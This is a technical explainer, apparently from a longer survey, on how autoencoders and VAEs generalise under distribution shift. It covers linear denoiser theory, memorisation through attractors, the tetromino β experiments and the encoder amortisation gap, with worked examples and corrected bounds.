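Data augmentation can lower or raise the error. Kausik and colleagues tried two kinds. In one experiment they repeated the same 1,000 images with fresh noise on every copy, up to a total of 6,000. In the other they built training sets half from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and half from STL10, a similar collection. Both methods raise N. This moves the model away from the peak and lowers the error if N already exceeds d, but if N is below d, a moderate amount of augmentation moves the model towards the peak and raises the error. Adjusting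 the strength of the training noise did not remove the peak.

The peak at N = d depends on using a fixed draw of noise for each training image. Kausik and colleagues also calculate the W that minimises the training error averaged over all possible noise, which is like repeating the training set endlessly with fresh noise each time. This W has the ordinary gains derived above, and its error has no such peak. Denoising autoencoders are usually trained with new noise each time an image is used, so they are probably closer to this case.

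### Tests on photographs

To check the formulas, Kausik and colleagues trained linear denoisers on CIFAR and tested them on 2,500 images each from CIFAR's test set, STL10 and SVHN, a set of street-level photos of house numbers. They varied N from 1,050 to 10,500. In the main experiment they projected the training images onto their first 25, 50, 100 or 150 principal directions and projected all test images onto the same subspace. The measured error, averaged over at least 200 draws of noise, differed from the predicted error by less than 1% on average, on the shifted datasets as well as on CIFAR.

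That figure measures how accurate the formula is. It does not mean that the denoiser removed 99% of the noise or reconstructed house numbers to within 1%. Projecting the test images also removes the part of them outside the training subspace, which is the only source of error in a plain linear autoencoder. When Kausik and colleagues left the images unprojected, the predictions followed the general shape of the measured curves, but the discrepancy was no longer negligible.

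The noise was also weak. In the appendix, the test pixels have a standard deviation of 5 before projection, while the noise on a whole image has a length of about 1, or roughly 0.018 per pixel. With noise this weak, the best gains are close to 1 in any direction with a reasonable amount of signal, so a shift within the subspace can add little error. The experiment is good evidence for the formula but much weaker evidence that linear denoisers tolerate a change of dataset under heavier noise.

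### Test data outside the subspace

Kausik and colleagues also give a theorem for test images X outside the subspace. Let Y be a set of images inside the subspace such that ‖X − Y‖ ≤ α, and let R(X) and R(Y) be the test errors. They claim that R(X) and R(Y) differ by at most α²σ₁(W + I)², where σ₁ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector.

The claim is false in general. Write u for the part of Y that the denoiser fails to reproduce, (I − W)Y, and v for (I − W)(X − Y). Expanding the square gives

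‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = 2⟨u, v⟩ + ‖v‖²

The published proof bounds ‖v‖² but omits the cross term 2⟨u, v⟩, so the theorem's bound can fail. For example, with one direction and a gain of 0.5, a clean value of 2 comes out as 1, with a squared error of 1, and a value of 2.2 comes out as 1.1, with a squared error of 1.21. The noise adds the same amount to both errors, so they still differ by 0.21. With α = 0.2, the theorem allows a difference of only 0.2² × 1.5² = 0.09.

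Taking square roots repairs the bound. For a given W and n test images, the triangle inequality gives

|√R(X) − √R(Y)| ≤ α σ₁(I − W) / √n

In the example, without noise, the left side is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Kausik and colleagues use a similar square-root form in their appendix, but write W + I where the derivation requires I − W.

Something stronger holds if Y is the perpendicular projection of X onto the training subspace. Reversing the part of the training noise that lies outside the subspace leaves the noise distribution unchanged, because Kausik and colleagues assume that it has no preferred direction. The reversal flips the sign of WΔ, where Δ = X − Y is the outside part of the test images, and has no effect on WY. The cross term therefore averages to zero over the training noise, and what remains is an exact formula:

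R(X) = R(Y) + ( ‖Δ‖² + average of ‖WΔ‖² ) / n

The denoiser loses all of the part of the input outside the subspace, as a plain linear autoencoder does, and any of that part that passes through W adds error inside the subspace. The formula agrees with a conjecture in the same appendix that R(Y) is a lower limit on the error. Kausik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the peak at N = d persists for images outside the subspace, and the formula supports this because R(Y) already contains that peak.

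### Where nonlinear models differ

A linear model's average error depends on the test data only through their mean and covariance, and so does the best choice of W. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same mean and covariance lead to the same linear denoiser, however different they look. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 have a variance of 2 in every direction, and a round Gaussian cloud with the same centre can have the same variance. The best linear denoiser shrinks both towards the centre by the same factor and has the same average error on both. A nonlinear denoiser trained on the circle can instead move noisy points towards the circle. On data from the cloud, it would push points near the centre outwards, and its error would rise.

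A linear map also treats every region of input space alike, which is why the line stretched tenfold caused no trouble. A nonlinear network whose last layer limits outputs to between 0 and 1 cannot reconstruct points far enough along a line to fall outside that range. Nonlinear networks can also memorise individual training examples and return them for nearby inputs, which a linear map cannot do.

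A linear autoencoder can easily reproduce new combinations of familiar factors if the factors add. Suppose an image of a striped elephant were the sum of an elephant image and a stripe pattern. Any linear model that reproduced both exactly would also reproduce their sum, even if it had never trained on it. But stripes on an elephant follow the shape of its body and disappear where another object covers it. Moving an object two pixels to the left also doesn't amount to adding a fixed pattern to the picture. The linear calculation does not cover these cases, which include most of the factor combinations that testers use.

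Pretorius and colleagues compared their equations for how a linear denoising autoencoder learns with training runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the equations also qualitatively matched the behaviour of nonlinear denoising autoencoders. This comparison covered only the course of training, so it does not establish that linear and nonlinear autoencoders respond alike to a shift in the data.

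## Memorisation and distance from the training examples

A nonlinear autoencoder can fit its training set by mapping every input near a training example to that example. Its training error is then close to zero, but it reconstructs a new image as one of the training images. When the data shifts slightly, the loss in reconstruction quality depends on how strongly the network pulls inputs towards its training examples and how far the new inputs are from those examples.

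### Training examples as attractors

One pass through the autoencoder maps an input x to f(x) = D(E(x)). A point x* is a fixed point if f(x*) = x*, so every training example that the network reproduces exactly is a fixed point. A fixed point is also an attractor if all sufficiently close inputs converge to it under repeated passes. The inputs that converge to x* form its basin of attraction.

To tell whether a fixed point is an attractor, we need the Jacobian J, the matrix of f's partial derivatives at x*. For a small displacement δ,

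f(x* + δ) ≈ x* + Jδ

so after t passes the displacement is about Jᵗδ. It shrinks to zero in every direction if all eigenvalues of J are below 1 in absolute value. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, x* is not an attractor.

In the linear autoencoder of the previous section, no single training example is an attractor of this kind. The autoencoder's projection P has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so one pass moves an input to the nearest point of the training subspace and further passes leave it there.

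Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) found in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* that deep networks behave differently. They trained a network of ten layers, each 1,024 units wide, on 500 photographs of 64 × 64 pixels until the loss fell below 10⁻⁸. At every photograph, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian were below 1 in magnitude. They then ran the loop from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of pure noise, and found no attractors besides the 500 training photographs. When they corrupted half of a training image, repeated passes still recovered the original far more often than chance, although some corrupted images ended at a different photograph that looked similar.

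Attractors also appeared in smaller experiments with 100 images, which combined six activation functions with five optimisers and several ways of setting the initial weights, wherever training reached a low enough loss. In a network trained on six points in a plane, where the basins are easy to draw, the basins did not follow straight-line distance, so the example a network returns need not be the one nearest to the input.

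A network whose training examples are attractors can still reproduce new inputs closely in a single pass. Suppose the training data are the whole numbers and the network has learned f(x) = x − 0.1·sin(2πx)/(2π). The slope is 0.9 at every whole number, so each one is an attractor, and an input of 0.3 comes within 0.01 of 0 after roughly 40 passes. Yet one pass moves no input by more than 0.016. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler found similar behaviour in a network with 2,000 handwritten digits as attractors, where one pass could leave a new digit looking almost unchanged but repeated passes turned it into a training digit.

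Autoencoders normally run only once, so how strongly they pull an input towards a training example matters more than whether they do so at all. In the earlier *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 digits and found that repeatedly feeding the output back in led to training examples more often when the networks were wider or deeper. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits turned arbitrary images into one of the 20 in a single pass. Such a network can do no better than a lookup that returns the closest training image. Convolutional networks memorise in this way only if they are deep enough, because in a shallow one each output pixel cannot depend on the whole image.

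All of these networks had far more capacity than their small training sets required. The experiments show that training can produce memorisation, but not how common it is in autoencoders with a bottleneck and a large training set.

### The same loop in latent space

Fumero and colleagues study the loop in latent space. They decode a code z and encode the result, which gives E(D(z)). Drawing the displacement E(D(z)) − z as an arrow at each z gives a latent vector field. Attractors are points where the surrounding arrows converge.

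The two loops have matching attractors. If x* is a fixed point of the input loop and z* = E(x*), then E(D(z*)) = E(x*) = z*. At these points the Jacobian is J_D·J_E for the input loop and J_E·J_D for the latent loop, and reversing the order of a matrix product does not change its non-zero eigenvalues. We can therefore look for memorised images in the latent space, which usually has far fewer dimensions.

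Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three collections of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They ran the latent loop from training images until it settled, decoded the resulting attractors, and measured the cosine similarity between each one and the closest training image. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the decoded attractors looked much like training images and the test error was high. Longer codes lowered both the similarity and the error. In another experiment, with 128-number codes, smaller training sets made the decoded attractors more similar to training images.

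A narrow code can thus produce the same symptom as a small training set, but it does so by making the network underfit, because the output has too few directions in which to vary. Cosine similarity is also a lenient test of memorisation. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two uncorrelated images with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 have a similarity of 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8. A blurred, typical-looking output could therefore score well without matching any particular training image.

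They also relate attractors to test error. Let a be the attractor nearest to the code E(x), and let L_D be the largest factor by which the decoder stretches distances. Then

||x − f(x)|| ≤ ||x − D(a)|| + L_D · ||E(x) − a||

The first term on the right is small if the decoded attractor resembles x, and the second is small if the attractors cover the latent space densely. The published version squares all three terms, which makes it false in general. For example, if both unsquared terms on the right are 1 and the two errors point the same way, the squared left side is 4, but the squared terms on the right add up to 2. The unsquared version is correct, but its proof works for any code a, attractor or not, so it doesn't show that attractors control the error.

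The path to an attractor can reveal a shift even when the reconstruction error does not. Fumero and colleagues computed the attractors of 2,000 training images for a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet. They scored each test image by the average distance between the points on its path and the nearest of these attractors. The table gives the AUROC, the probability (in per cent) that a random image from the other dataset scores higher than a random ImageNet image. Guessing would give 50.

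| Score | SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from path to training attractors | 91.2 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 91.3 |
| Reconstruction error | 49.5 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 23.6 |
| Distance to the training distribution, scaled by its covariance | 58.0 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| Mean distance to 2,000 training neighbours | 42.6 | 32.4 | 89.4 | 68.6 |

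The neighbour baseline is weak because an average over 2,000 neighbours gives little information about the closest ones. The gap between the first two rows is still large on every dataset. The method detects that an image comes from a different source than the training data, but it does not measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs that image.

### The tetromino experiments

Distance from the training data limits the error but does not determine it. Let xᵢ be the training example nearest to a test image x, at distance d(x), and let eᵢ be the length of the reconstruction error on xᵢ. If one pass stretches the distance between x and xᵢ by a factor of at most L, the triangle inequality gives

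||x − f(x)|| ≤ eᵢ + (1 + L)·d(x)

A network that returns xᵢ exactly for both images has eᵢ = 0 and L = 0, and its error on x is d(x). A network that copies its input has L = 1 and no error, although the bound allows an error of up to 2d(x). Only experiments can show where a trained network falls between these cases.

Bozkurt and colleagues ran such experiments with over 6,000 VAEs. Their dataset has 163,840 colour images of the J-shaped piece at 32 × 32 pixels, with varying rotation, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. Besides a random half, they used the checkerboard and the two ways of shrinking the training set from the section on measurement:

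| Split | Training images | Effect on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 81,920 | Test images have close training neighbours |
| Checkerboard | 82,021 | Test images have no training neighbours in their own cell |
| Fewer images, full factor ranges | From about 8,000 | Distances grow as images disappear |
| Fewer images, narrower factor ranges | From about 8,000 | Distances stay about the same |

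The main experiments used fully connected encoders and decoders with one or three hidden layers of 512 units and a code of ten numbers. They covered 12 values of β from 0.001 to 5 and repeated each setting five times from new initial weights.

On the random half, the three-layer models did better than the one-layer models at every β, and there was no sign of memorisation. With 16,384 training images spread over the full factor ranges, the three-layer models at higher values of β began to output pieces that looked like training images instead of the test image. When the same number of images came from narrower ranges, the results for three-layer models hardly changed with the size of the training set. The spacing of the images seemed to matter more than their number, but this comparison doesn't completely isolate distance, because narrower ranges also leave the network with fewer different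 images to represent.

The checkerboard is a cleaner comparison because it has as many training images as the random half and the same range for every factor. The models did worse on it than on the random half, and about as well as on the random split with 16,384 images, which has similar nearest-neighbour distances to the checkerboard.

It may seem odd that a checkerboard costs as much as losing four fifths of the training set. The reason is that distances change slowly with sample size when there are five factors. If n points fill a five-dimensional region evenly, the typical gap between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/5). Cutting n by a factor of five widens the gap by a factor of 5^(1/5), or only about 1.38. The checkerboard needs to push the nearest training image only about 38% further away to have the same effect. (This treats all factors alike. In pixels, one step of rotation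 changes an image most and one step of size changes it least.)

### Why lowering β usually helped

Bozkurt and colleagues found that VAEs memorised more at high β than at low β in most settings, even though the rate, which β weights in the objective, looks like a regulariser. In the three-layer models trained on 16,384 images, memorisation was visible at high β and disappeared at low β. Reconstructions of new images improved as β fell, and the ordinary ELBO on test data, which also includes the rate, was best at β = 0.1.

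To see what memorisation means in a VAE, consider a decoder with unlimited capacity. During training it receives the code z from different images with different probabilities, and its best output is the corresponding average:

D(z) = Σₙ wₙ(z)·xₙ, where wₙ(z) = q(z|xₙ) / Σₘ q(z|xₘ)

If one training image's weight is close to 1, the decoder returns that image. On the checkerboard, for the quarter of test images farthest from the training images, the three-layer model's reconstructions were closer to the weighted average of training images than to the test images, while the one-layer model's reconstructions were closer to the test images.

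High β may make memorisation worse because a real decoder learns the formula only at codes that occur in training. High β spreads the codes until they fill the gaps between training images, so the decoder is trained to return those images for the codes in between. With low β, the code distributions can be so narrow that the gaps are almost empty, and the decoder can interpolate smoothly there. This explanation is plausible but not established. The formula alone suggests the opposite effect, because low β favours a small standard deviation σ, which gives the nearest training image more weight. For example, if two training images have codes centred at −1 and 1 with the same σ, the second image has a weight at z = 0.2 of 0.60 when σ = 1 but 0.99 when σ = 0.3.

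Bozkurt and colleagues trace the effect to one part of the rate. Averaged over the training set, the rate is

average rate = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

where I(x; z) is the information that the code carries about which training image produced it, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole training set. The information cannot exceed log N, which is 9.7 nats for 16,384 images, and it had already reached that ceiling when β fell below 1. Further improvement at lower β must therefore have involved the second term, which penalises the codes for not looking like a Gaussian cloud as a group. When they trained models with only that term in the penalty, the results were almost the same as with the full rate. With only the information term, they were very different.

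A Gaussian cloud may be a poor shape for the data. A piece that turns through 360° returns to its starting orientation, so a loop is a natural code for its rotation, and filling a cloud with loops requires some distortion. The decoders' weights grew with β, which suggests that the stronger penalty made the decoders more complicated.

One exception was one-layer models on sparse data, whose error on new images fell at first as β decreased and then rose again. Stopping training early removed the rise, so ordinary overfitting probably caused it. Convolutional models followed the same pattern more weakly. The error of three-layer ones fell steadily as β decreased, while the error of one-layer ones rose again only slightly. On 3dShapes, a dataset of rendered rooms with coloured objects, the three-layer models also did best at an intermediate β, more clearly than the one-layer models did.

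The benefit also depends on the measure. On the random half and in the one-layer models, values of β near 1 gave the best test ELBO even where a lower β gave better reconstructions. Nor does β = 0.1 carry over directly to other VAEs. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of variance s², multiplying the objective by 2s² turns it into

−||x − D(z)||² − 2s²β · rate

up to a constant. Only the product s²β matters, so halving the assumed variance has the same effect on training as halving β.

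### Model size under a shift

The same study compares nine model sizes at β = 1, with one, two or three layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units. On the random half, larger models generalised better. On the checkerboard and on the random split with 16,384 images, all three-layer models did much worse, and width made little difference. A model chosen for its score on a random split could therefore be the wrong choice for new factor combinations.

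A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Bozkurt and colleagues trained VAEs on all MNIST digits except nines, then tested how they reconstructed nines. A model with one hidden layer of 400 units produced passable nines. A model with three such layers often produced something close to a single training image of another digit. Across 17 architectures, the number of layers affected the results more than the number of parameters.

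These results do not show how error changes with model size in general, because the models were small and had at most three layers. Some of the damage at β = 1 also disappeared at β = 0.1, where the three-layer models had nearly the same test ELBO as the one-layer models on the harder splits. Capacity and regularisation have to be varied together to determine which is responsible.

### What the generalisation bounds assume

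Theory offers little help with these cases. Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, prove a bound that covers both the encoder and the decoder. They define the generalisation gap as the average loss between a new data point and an output decoded from a random prior code, minus the average reconstruction loss on the training set. For m training examples, its size is at most

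(√2·R/m) Σᵢ √( rateᵢ + I(x̂ᵢ; xᵢ | zᵢ) )

Here R limits how widely the loss can vary, rateᵢ is the expected rate for the i-th training example, and the last term measures how much the output x̂ᵢ still depends on the training example once the code is known. A decoder that has memorised its training data can make this term large.

The bound shrinks when the rate falls, but the tetromino models often did better when a lower β let the rate rise. These results are compatible because a model can have a small gap even when both of its losses are large, and because the loss on random prior codes is a different quantity from the reconstruction error on a new input.

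More importantly, the proof assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Adding a correction for a shift in distribution wouldn't give a useful bound here. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, the shift changes the average loss by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. The checkerboard's training and test regions don't overlap, so this distance is 1, its maximum, and the correction is B, as large as the loss itself can be. It would be the same for any test images outside the training region, however near or far. A useful bound would have to account for how far apart the images are and how the network behaves between them, as the inequality with d(x) does.

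### Distance in large image autoencoders

For large photographs, the distance to the nearest whole training image is probably the wrong measure of how far a photograph is from the training data. Bozkurt and colleagues expect test images in real datasets to differ substantially from their nearest training neighbours, because real images vary in so many ways. Yet good tokenizers reconstruct held-out photographs well. Many tokenizers divide the image into a grid. At a downsampling factor of 16, a 256 × 256 image has 16 × 16 = 256 code entries, so a million training images provide 256 million local examples. Parts of a new photograph may closely resemble some of these examples even if the whole photograph is not close to any training image.

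Published comparisons between datasets are consistent with this but rarely controlled. *IDEAL* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of the tokenizer VQGAN with their rFID on ImageNet. A version trained on OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, scores 1.19, while two versions trained on ImageNet score 1.49 and 4.98. The OpenImages version also uses code vectors of 4 numbers, while the others use vectors of 256. We therefore can't isolate the effect of changing the dataset from this comparison, but we can see that differences in design can outweigh it. Kubaty and colleagues' search for better code entries on COCO, described earlier, is more informative about the encoder, but it doesn't rule out extra decoder error.

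Satellite and medical images are further from the training data. Fumero and colleagues computed attractors of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by starting the latent loop from 4,096 random codes. The decoded attractors were geometric patterns and textures and showed no sign of stored photographs. The researchers then approximated the codes of 500 images from each of six datasets by combining small numbers of attractors. On every dataset, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue, this worked better than combining random orthogonal codes. The attractors therefore capture structure that very different images share. But approximating a code well does not show that the autoencoder reconstructs tissue as accurately as ordinary photographs.

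The evidence from infrared images is less direct still. *From 2D Grids to 1D Tokens* (Xian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen TiTok tokenizer to help merge infrared with visible photographs, and to help merge pairs of medical scans. On the medical scans, replacing TiTok with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, lowered the structural similarity of the merged images from 0.74 to 0.45. TiTok's codes evidently kept something useful about images unlike ordinary photographs. But the merging network also received fine detail straight from the original images, so its output can be sharp even if TiTok's own reconstruction is not. A version with 32 code entries also produced better merged images than one with 128, although longer codes normally give better reconstructions.

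A direct test would train one copy of the same tokenizer on each of two image collections and evaluate both copies on both collections, reporting the error for each image and correcting for image complexity. Faces and printed text would be good additions, because an error of a few pixels can change a person's expression or turn one letter into another. An average over everyday photographs can easily hide such errors.

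In some recent tokenizers, the encoder and decoder are trained on different data. *IDEAL* uses a frozen encoder from SigLIP2, a model trained separately on images and text, and trains the remaining parts on ImageNet. A test image can therefore fall within the range of the encoder's training data but outside the decoder's. The encoder may also discard detail from images that fall within both ranges. When Chen, Diao and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet images from different layers of SigLIP2, rFID rose from 0.66 at layer 12 to 0.85 at layer 24, because the deeper features keep information about an image's content but lose some of its colour and texture. Part of the error in such a system therefore does not come from distance from the training images.

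## Encoder error on new inputs

Classical variational inference searches for the best code distribution for each input by optimising a separate mean and standard deviation for every coordinate of its code. A VAE normally avoids this optimisation by training one encoder to predict those numbers in a single pass, as Chen describes. This is called amortised inference because the computation spent on training is reused for every later input. The predicted distribution can differ from the best one, and the difference may be larger for inputs unlike the training data.

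### Two gaps between the likelihood and the ELBO

The log-likelihood log p(x) exceeds the ELBO by KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ), where p(z|x) is the exact posterior over codes. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this difference in two. Let q be the encoder's distribution for x, and let q* be the one with the highest ELBO among all the distributions the encoder is allowed to output, usually Gaussians with independent coordinates. Then

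log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ log p(x) − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which equals KL( q* ‖ p(z|x) ). A better encoder cannot reduce this gap, which can arise, for example, because the exact posterior has two peaks and a Gaussian has only one. The second bracket is the amortisation gap, which a better prediction from the encoder would remove.

An amortisation gap can have several causes. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) distinguishes two: the loss that would remain even with the best possible encoder settings, and the loss from training that stopped short of those settings. Both can occur on training inputs. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, describe a cause that affects only new inputs. An encoder can predict the best distribution for every training image and still predict badly for new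 images because it has overfitted. Allowing more flexible distributions does not by itself fix this.

### An example with a perfect decoder

Suppose the code z is a single number with a standard normal prior, and x given z is normal with mean 2z and variance 1. The decoder describes this process exactly. The exact posterior is then a Gaussian with mean 0.4x and variance 0.2. Suppose also that the encoder's training inputs all lay between −3 and 3. The encoder outputs the exact posterior for inputs in that range, but its output stays constant beyond either end, so every x above 3 gets a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.2.

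For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. For x above 3 the encoder therefore loses

(0.4x − 1.2)² / (2 × 0.2) = 0.4(x − 3)² nats

| x | Correct mean | Encoder's mean | ELBO lost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The decoder is perfect and the approximation gap is zero everywhere, so the whole loss is amortisation gap.

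The encoder error worsens one term of the ELBO and improves the other. At x = 5, the reconstruction term is 2.88 nats worse than with the correct posterior, but the rate is 1.28 nats lower, because the encoder's mean is closer to the prior's. Anyone who monitored only the rate would think the model was doing well. Averaging can also hide the error. If test inputs follow the model's own distribution, about 18% lie beyond ±3, but the error lowers the ELBO by an average of only 0.14 nats over all inputs.

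The example also shows that the amortisation gap is not quite the same as encoder error measured by squared distance. The decoder would reproduce x = 5 exactly from z = 2.5, but the best distribution is centred on 2 because the prior pulls it towards zero. Even if an encoder had no amortisation gap, decoding its mean would still give a squared error of 1, and a search for the code with the smallest squared error would attribute that error to the encoder.

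### Encoders overfit more than decoders

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps in trained VAEs by freezing the decoder and optimising the code distribution separately for each of 1,000 images (100 for CIFAR-10). They estimated log p(x) with two compute-intensive sampling methods, both of which give lower bounds, and took the higher result. The table shows the gaps in nats per image for ordinary Gaussian encoders.

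| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to three bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 |

These gaps are for training images, so they show how far an encoder falls short even on data it has already seen. Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

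On new images, a larger encoder may not be the best choice. Cremer and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tracked the approximation and amortisation gaps on 100 training and 100 validation images. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model. A model with a larger encoder and one with a more flexible code distribution ended with similar log-likelihoods on validation images, but the model with the larger encoder had a clearly lower ELBO.

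The effect of extra parameters also depends on where they are added. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues made the code ten times longer without changing the width of the other layers, which raised the test ELBO and shrank the amortisation gap. When they kept the code short and widened the other layers of the encoder and decoder, the test ELBO first rose and then fell.

Zhang, Hayes and Barber isolated the encoder's share of a VAE's overfitting. They trained the VAE on black-and-white MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the test ELBO worsened during training. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder on the test images. With this encoder, the test ELBO was nearly stable over the same 1,000 epochs, so the decoder had overfitted only slightly.

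Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. The encoder receives the same images in every epoch, whereas the decoder receives codes newly sampled from the encoder's distributions and so rarely gets the same input twice. This randomness acts as data augmentation for the decoder alone.

### Refitting the code for each input

The most direct remedy is to optimise the mean and standard deviation separately for each new input at test time, which amortisation avoids. The encoder's output provides the starting values, and gradient ascent on that input's ELBO adjusts them while the decoder stays fixed. In the example above, the gradient with respect to the mean m is 5(0.4x − m), so each step with a step size of 0.1 halves the distance to the correct mean. At x = 5, the first three steps move the mean from 1.2 to 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9, and the loss falls from 1.6 nats to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025.

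Real decoders need more computation. Cremer and colleagues started from the prior, averaged over 100 random codes at every step, and stopped only when ten successive checks, 100 steps apart, showed no improvement. This takes at least 1,000 steps per image, which is acceptable for a measurement but too slow for most applications.

Starting from the encoder's output takes much less computation. Zhang, Hayes and Barber tested this in lossless compression, where a higher ELBO means a smaller file. Seven steps per image reduced the size of MNIST digits from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per pixel but more than doubled the time. On CIFAR-10, eight steps reduced the size from 4.602 to 4.585 bits per colour value and increased the time by up to 46%. Decompressing a file requires the same code distribution as compressing it, so the receiver has to repeat the steps.

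Some VAEs include refinement steps in training as well. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) point out that memory use and computation then grow with the number of steps.

Refitting depends on the encoder only for a starting point, so it can work even if the encoder has learned nothing about the new input. But gradient ascent can stop at a poor local optimum, particularly when the encoder starts it far from the right code. A large gain from refitting can also indicate that the input is unfamiliar, and a detection score called likelihood regret is based on this idea.

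### Training the encoder on samples from the model

An encoder that overfits needs more training inputs, which the decoder can generate. Zhang, Hayes and Barber train a VAE as usual and freeze its decoder. They then draw codes from the prior, decode them into new images, and train the encoder to maximise the ELBO on those images. If the decoder modelled the data perfectly, this would amount to training on an unlimited supply of real data. In the example above, about 18% of such samples would lie beyond ±3, so the encoder would learn to encode inputs in that region.

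The idea goes back to the wake-sleep algorithm of the 1990s, which also trains an encoder on a model's own samples but minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which does not necessarily raise the ELBO. Zhang, Hayes and Barber compared the methods under ideal conditions by using a trained VAE to generate the data, so that the correct decoder was known. With 10,000 generated training images, the wake-sleep objective gave a better test ELBO than ordinary training, and their own version did better still.

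A decoder trained on real images is never perfect, and its samples may not look enough like the data. An encoder trained only on such samples may be less accurate on real images. Zhang, Hayes and Barber therefore train the encoder on half real images and half samples. For CIFAR-10, where decoding codes from the prior can produce blurry or invalid images, they make samples by encoding training images and decoding the results. These samples are more realistic but presumably closer to the training set.

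They compared the method with an earlier one that adds noise to the encoder's input during training. Scores are in bits per pixel or colour value on test images, so lower is better. The noise column shows the score for the best noise strength they tried.

| Test images | Ordinary encoder | Added noise | Half samples | Gain from samples (nats per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.187 | about 7 |
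| MNIST, greyscale | 1.543 | 1.515 | 1.513 | about 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.592 | 4.591 | 4.572 | about 43 |

Every column used the same decoder, so the gains in nats are lower bounds on the ordinary encoder's amortisation gap on test images. Noise helped almost as much on greyscale digits but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. The strongest noise made all three scores worse than no noise did.

In the compression test, an encoder trained on samples did as well as the seven or eight refitting steps, adding time to training but none per image. When Zhang, Hayes and Barber used samples from the start of training, results improved on black-and-white digits but became worse than an ordinary VAE's on greyscale ones, probably because the early decoder could not yet produce valid images. Training for less time may also avoid part of the problem. The VAE in their compression test, which had a short code and trained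 for only 100 epochs, scored 0.185 on black-and-white digits before any remedy.

A related method, compositional consistency, trains the encoder on decoded images of new factor combinations.

### Synthetic images from diffusion models

A better generator should produce fewer unrealistic images. Xiao and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. They train it on the VAE's training set, generate many new images, and train the whole VAE on these instead of the originals.

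On CIFAR-10, this method gave a higher test ELBO and a smaller amortisation gap than ordinary training or data augmentation. Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were consistent with those on CIFAR-10. The method also clearly beat the half-and-half method of Zhang, Hayes and Barber, and combining the two brought no further gain.

Xiao and colleagues argue that augmentation helps less than a diffusion model because it transforms one image at a time. It cannot produce intermediates between two training images, and it can produce invalid images, such as a mirrored 2. A diffusion model learns from the whole training set and can interpolate between images.

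The VAE is as fast as before at test time, but the method requires training the diffusion model and generating the images. On CIFAR-10, a synthetic set of 500,000 images, about ten times the size of the original training set, was enough. A synthetic set no larger than the original gave no advantage over ordinary training.

The synthetic images cannot contain information about the real population beyond what the original training set and the diffusion model's design provide. If every training photograph was taken in daylight, the diffusion model cannot reliably generate accurate images of the same scenes at night. For data other than images, a good diffusion model may not be available.

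### Encoders that adapt to the input

Pollastro and colleagues try to obtain the benefit of refitting in a single pass. They train an ordinary VAE and freeze the encoder's weights φ₀. A second network h, called a hypernetwork, then receives the input and outputs a change to those weights:

φ(x) = φ₀ + h(x)

The encoder processes x with the adjusted weights. To keep the hypernetwork small, h produces the changes one block of weights at a time.

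In a controlled test by Pollastro and colleagues, two hidden numbers determined three observed ones, and the decoder was fixed to the true process. The adaptive encoder raised the ELBO from −7.83 to −6.36. It also reduced the distance between its mean and the peak of the exact posterior from 1.44 to 0.56, in units of the posterior's spread. These results were measured on the 5,000 training examples, so they show that the adaptive encoder fits the training data better, but not that it generalises better.

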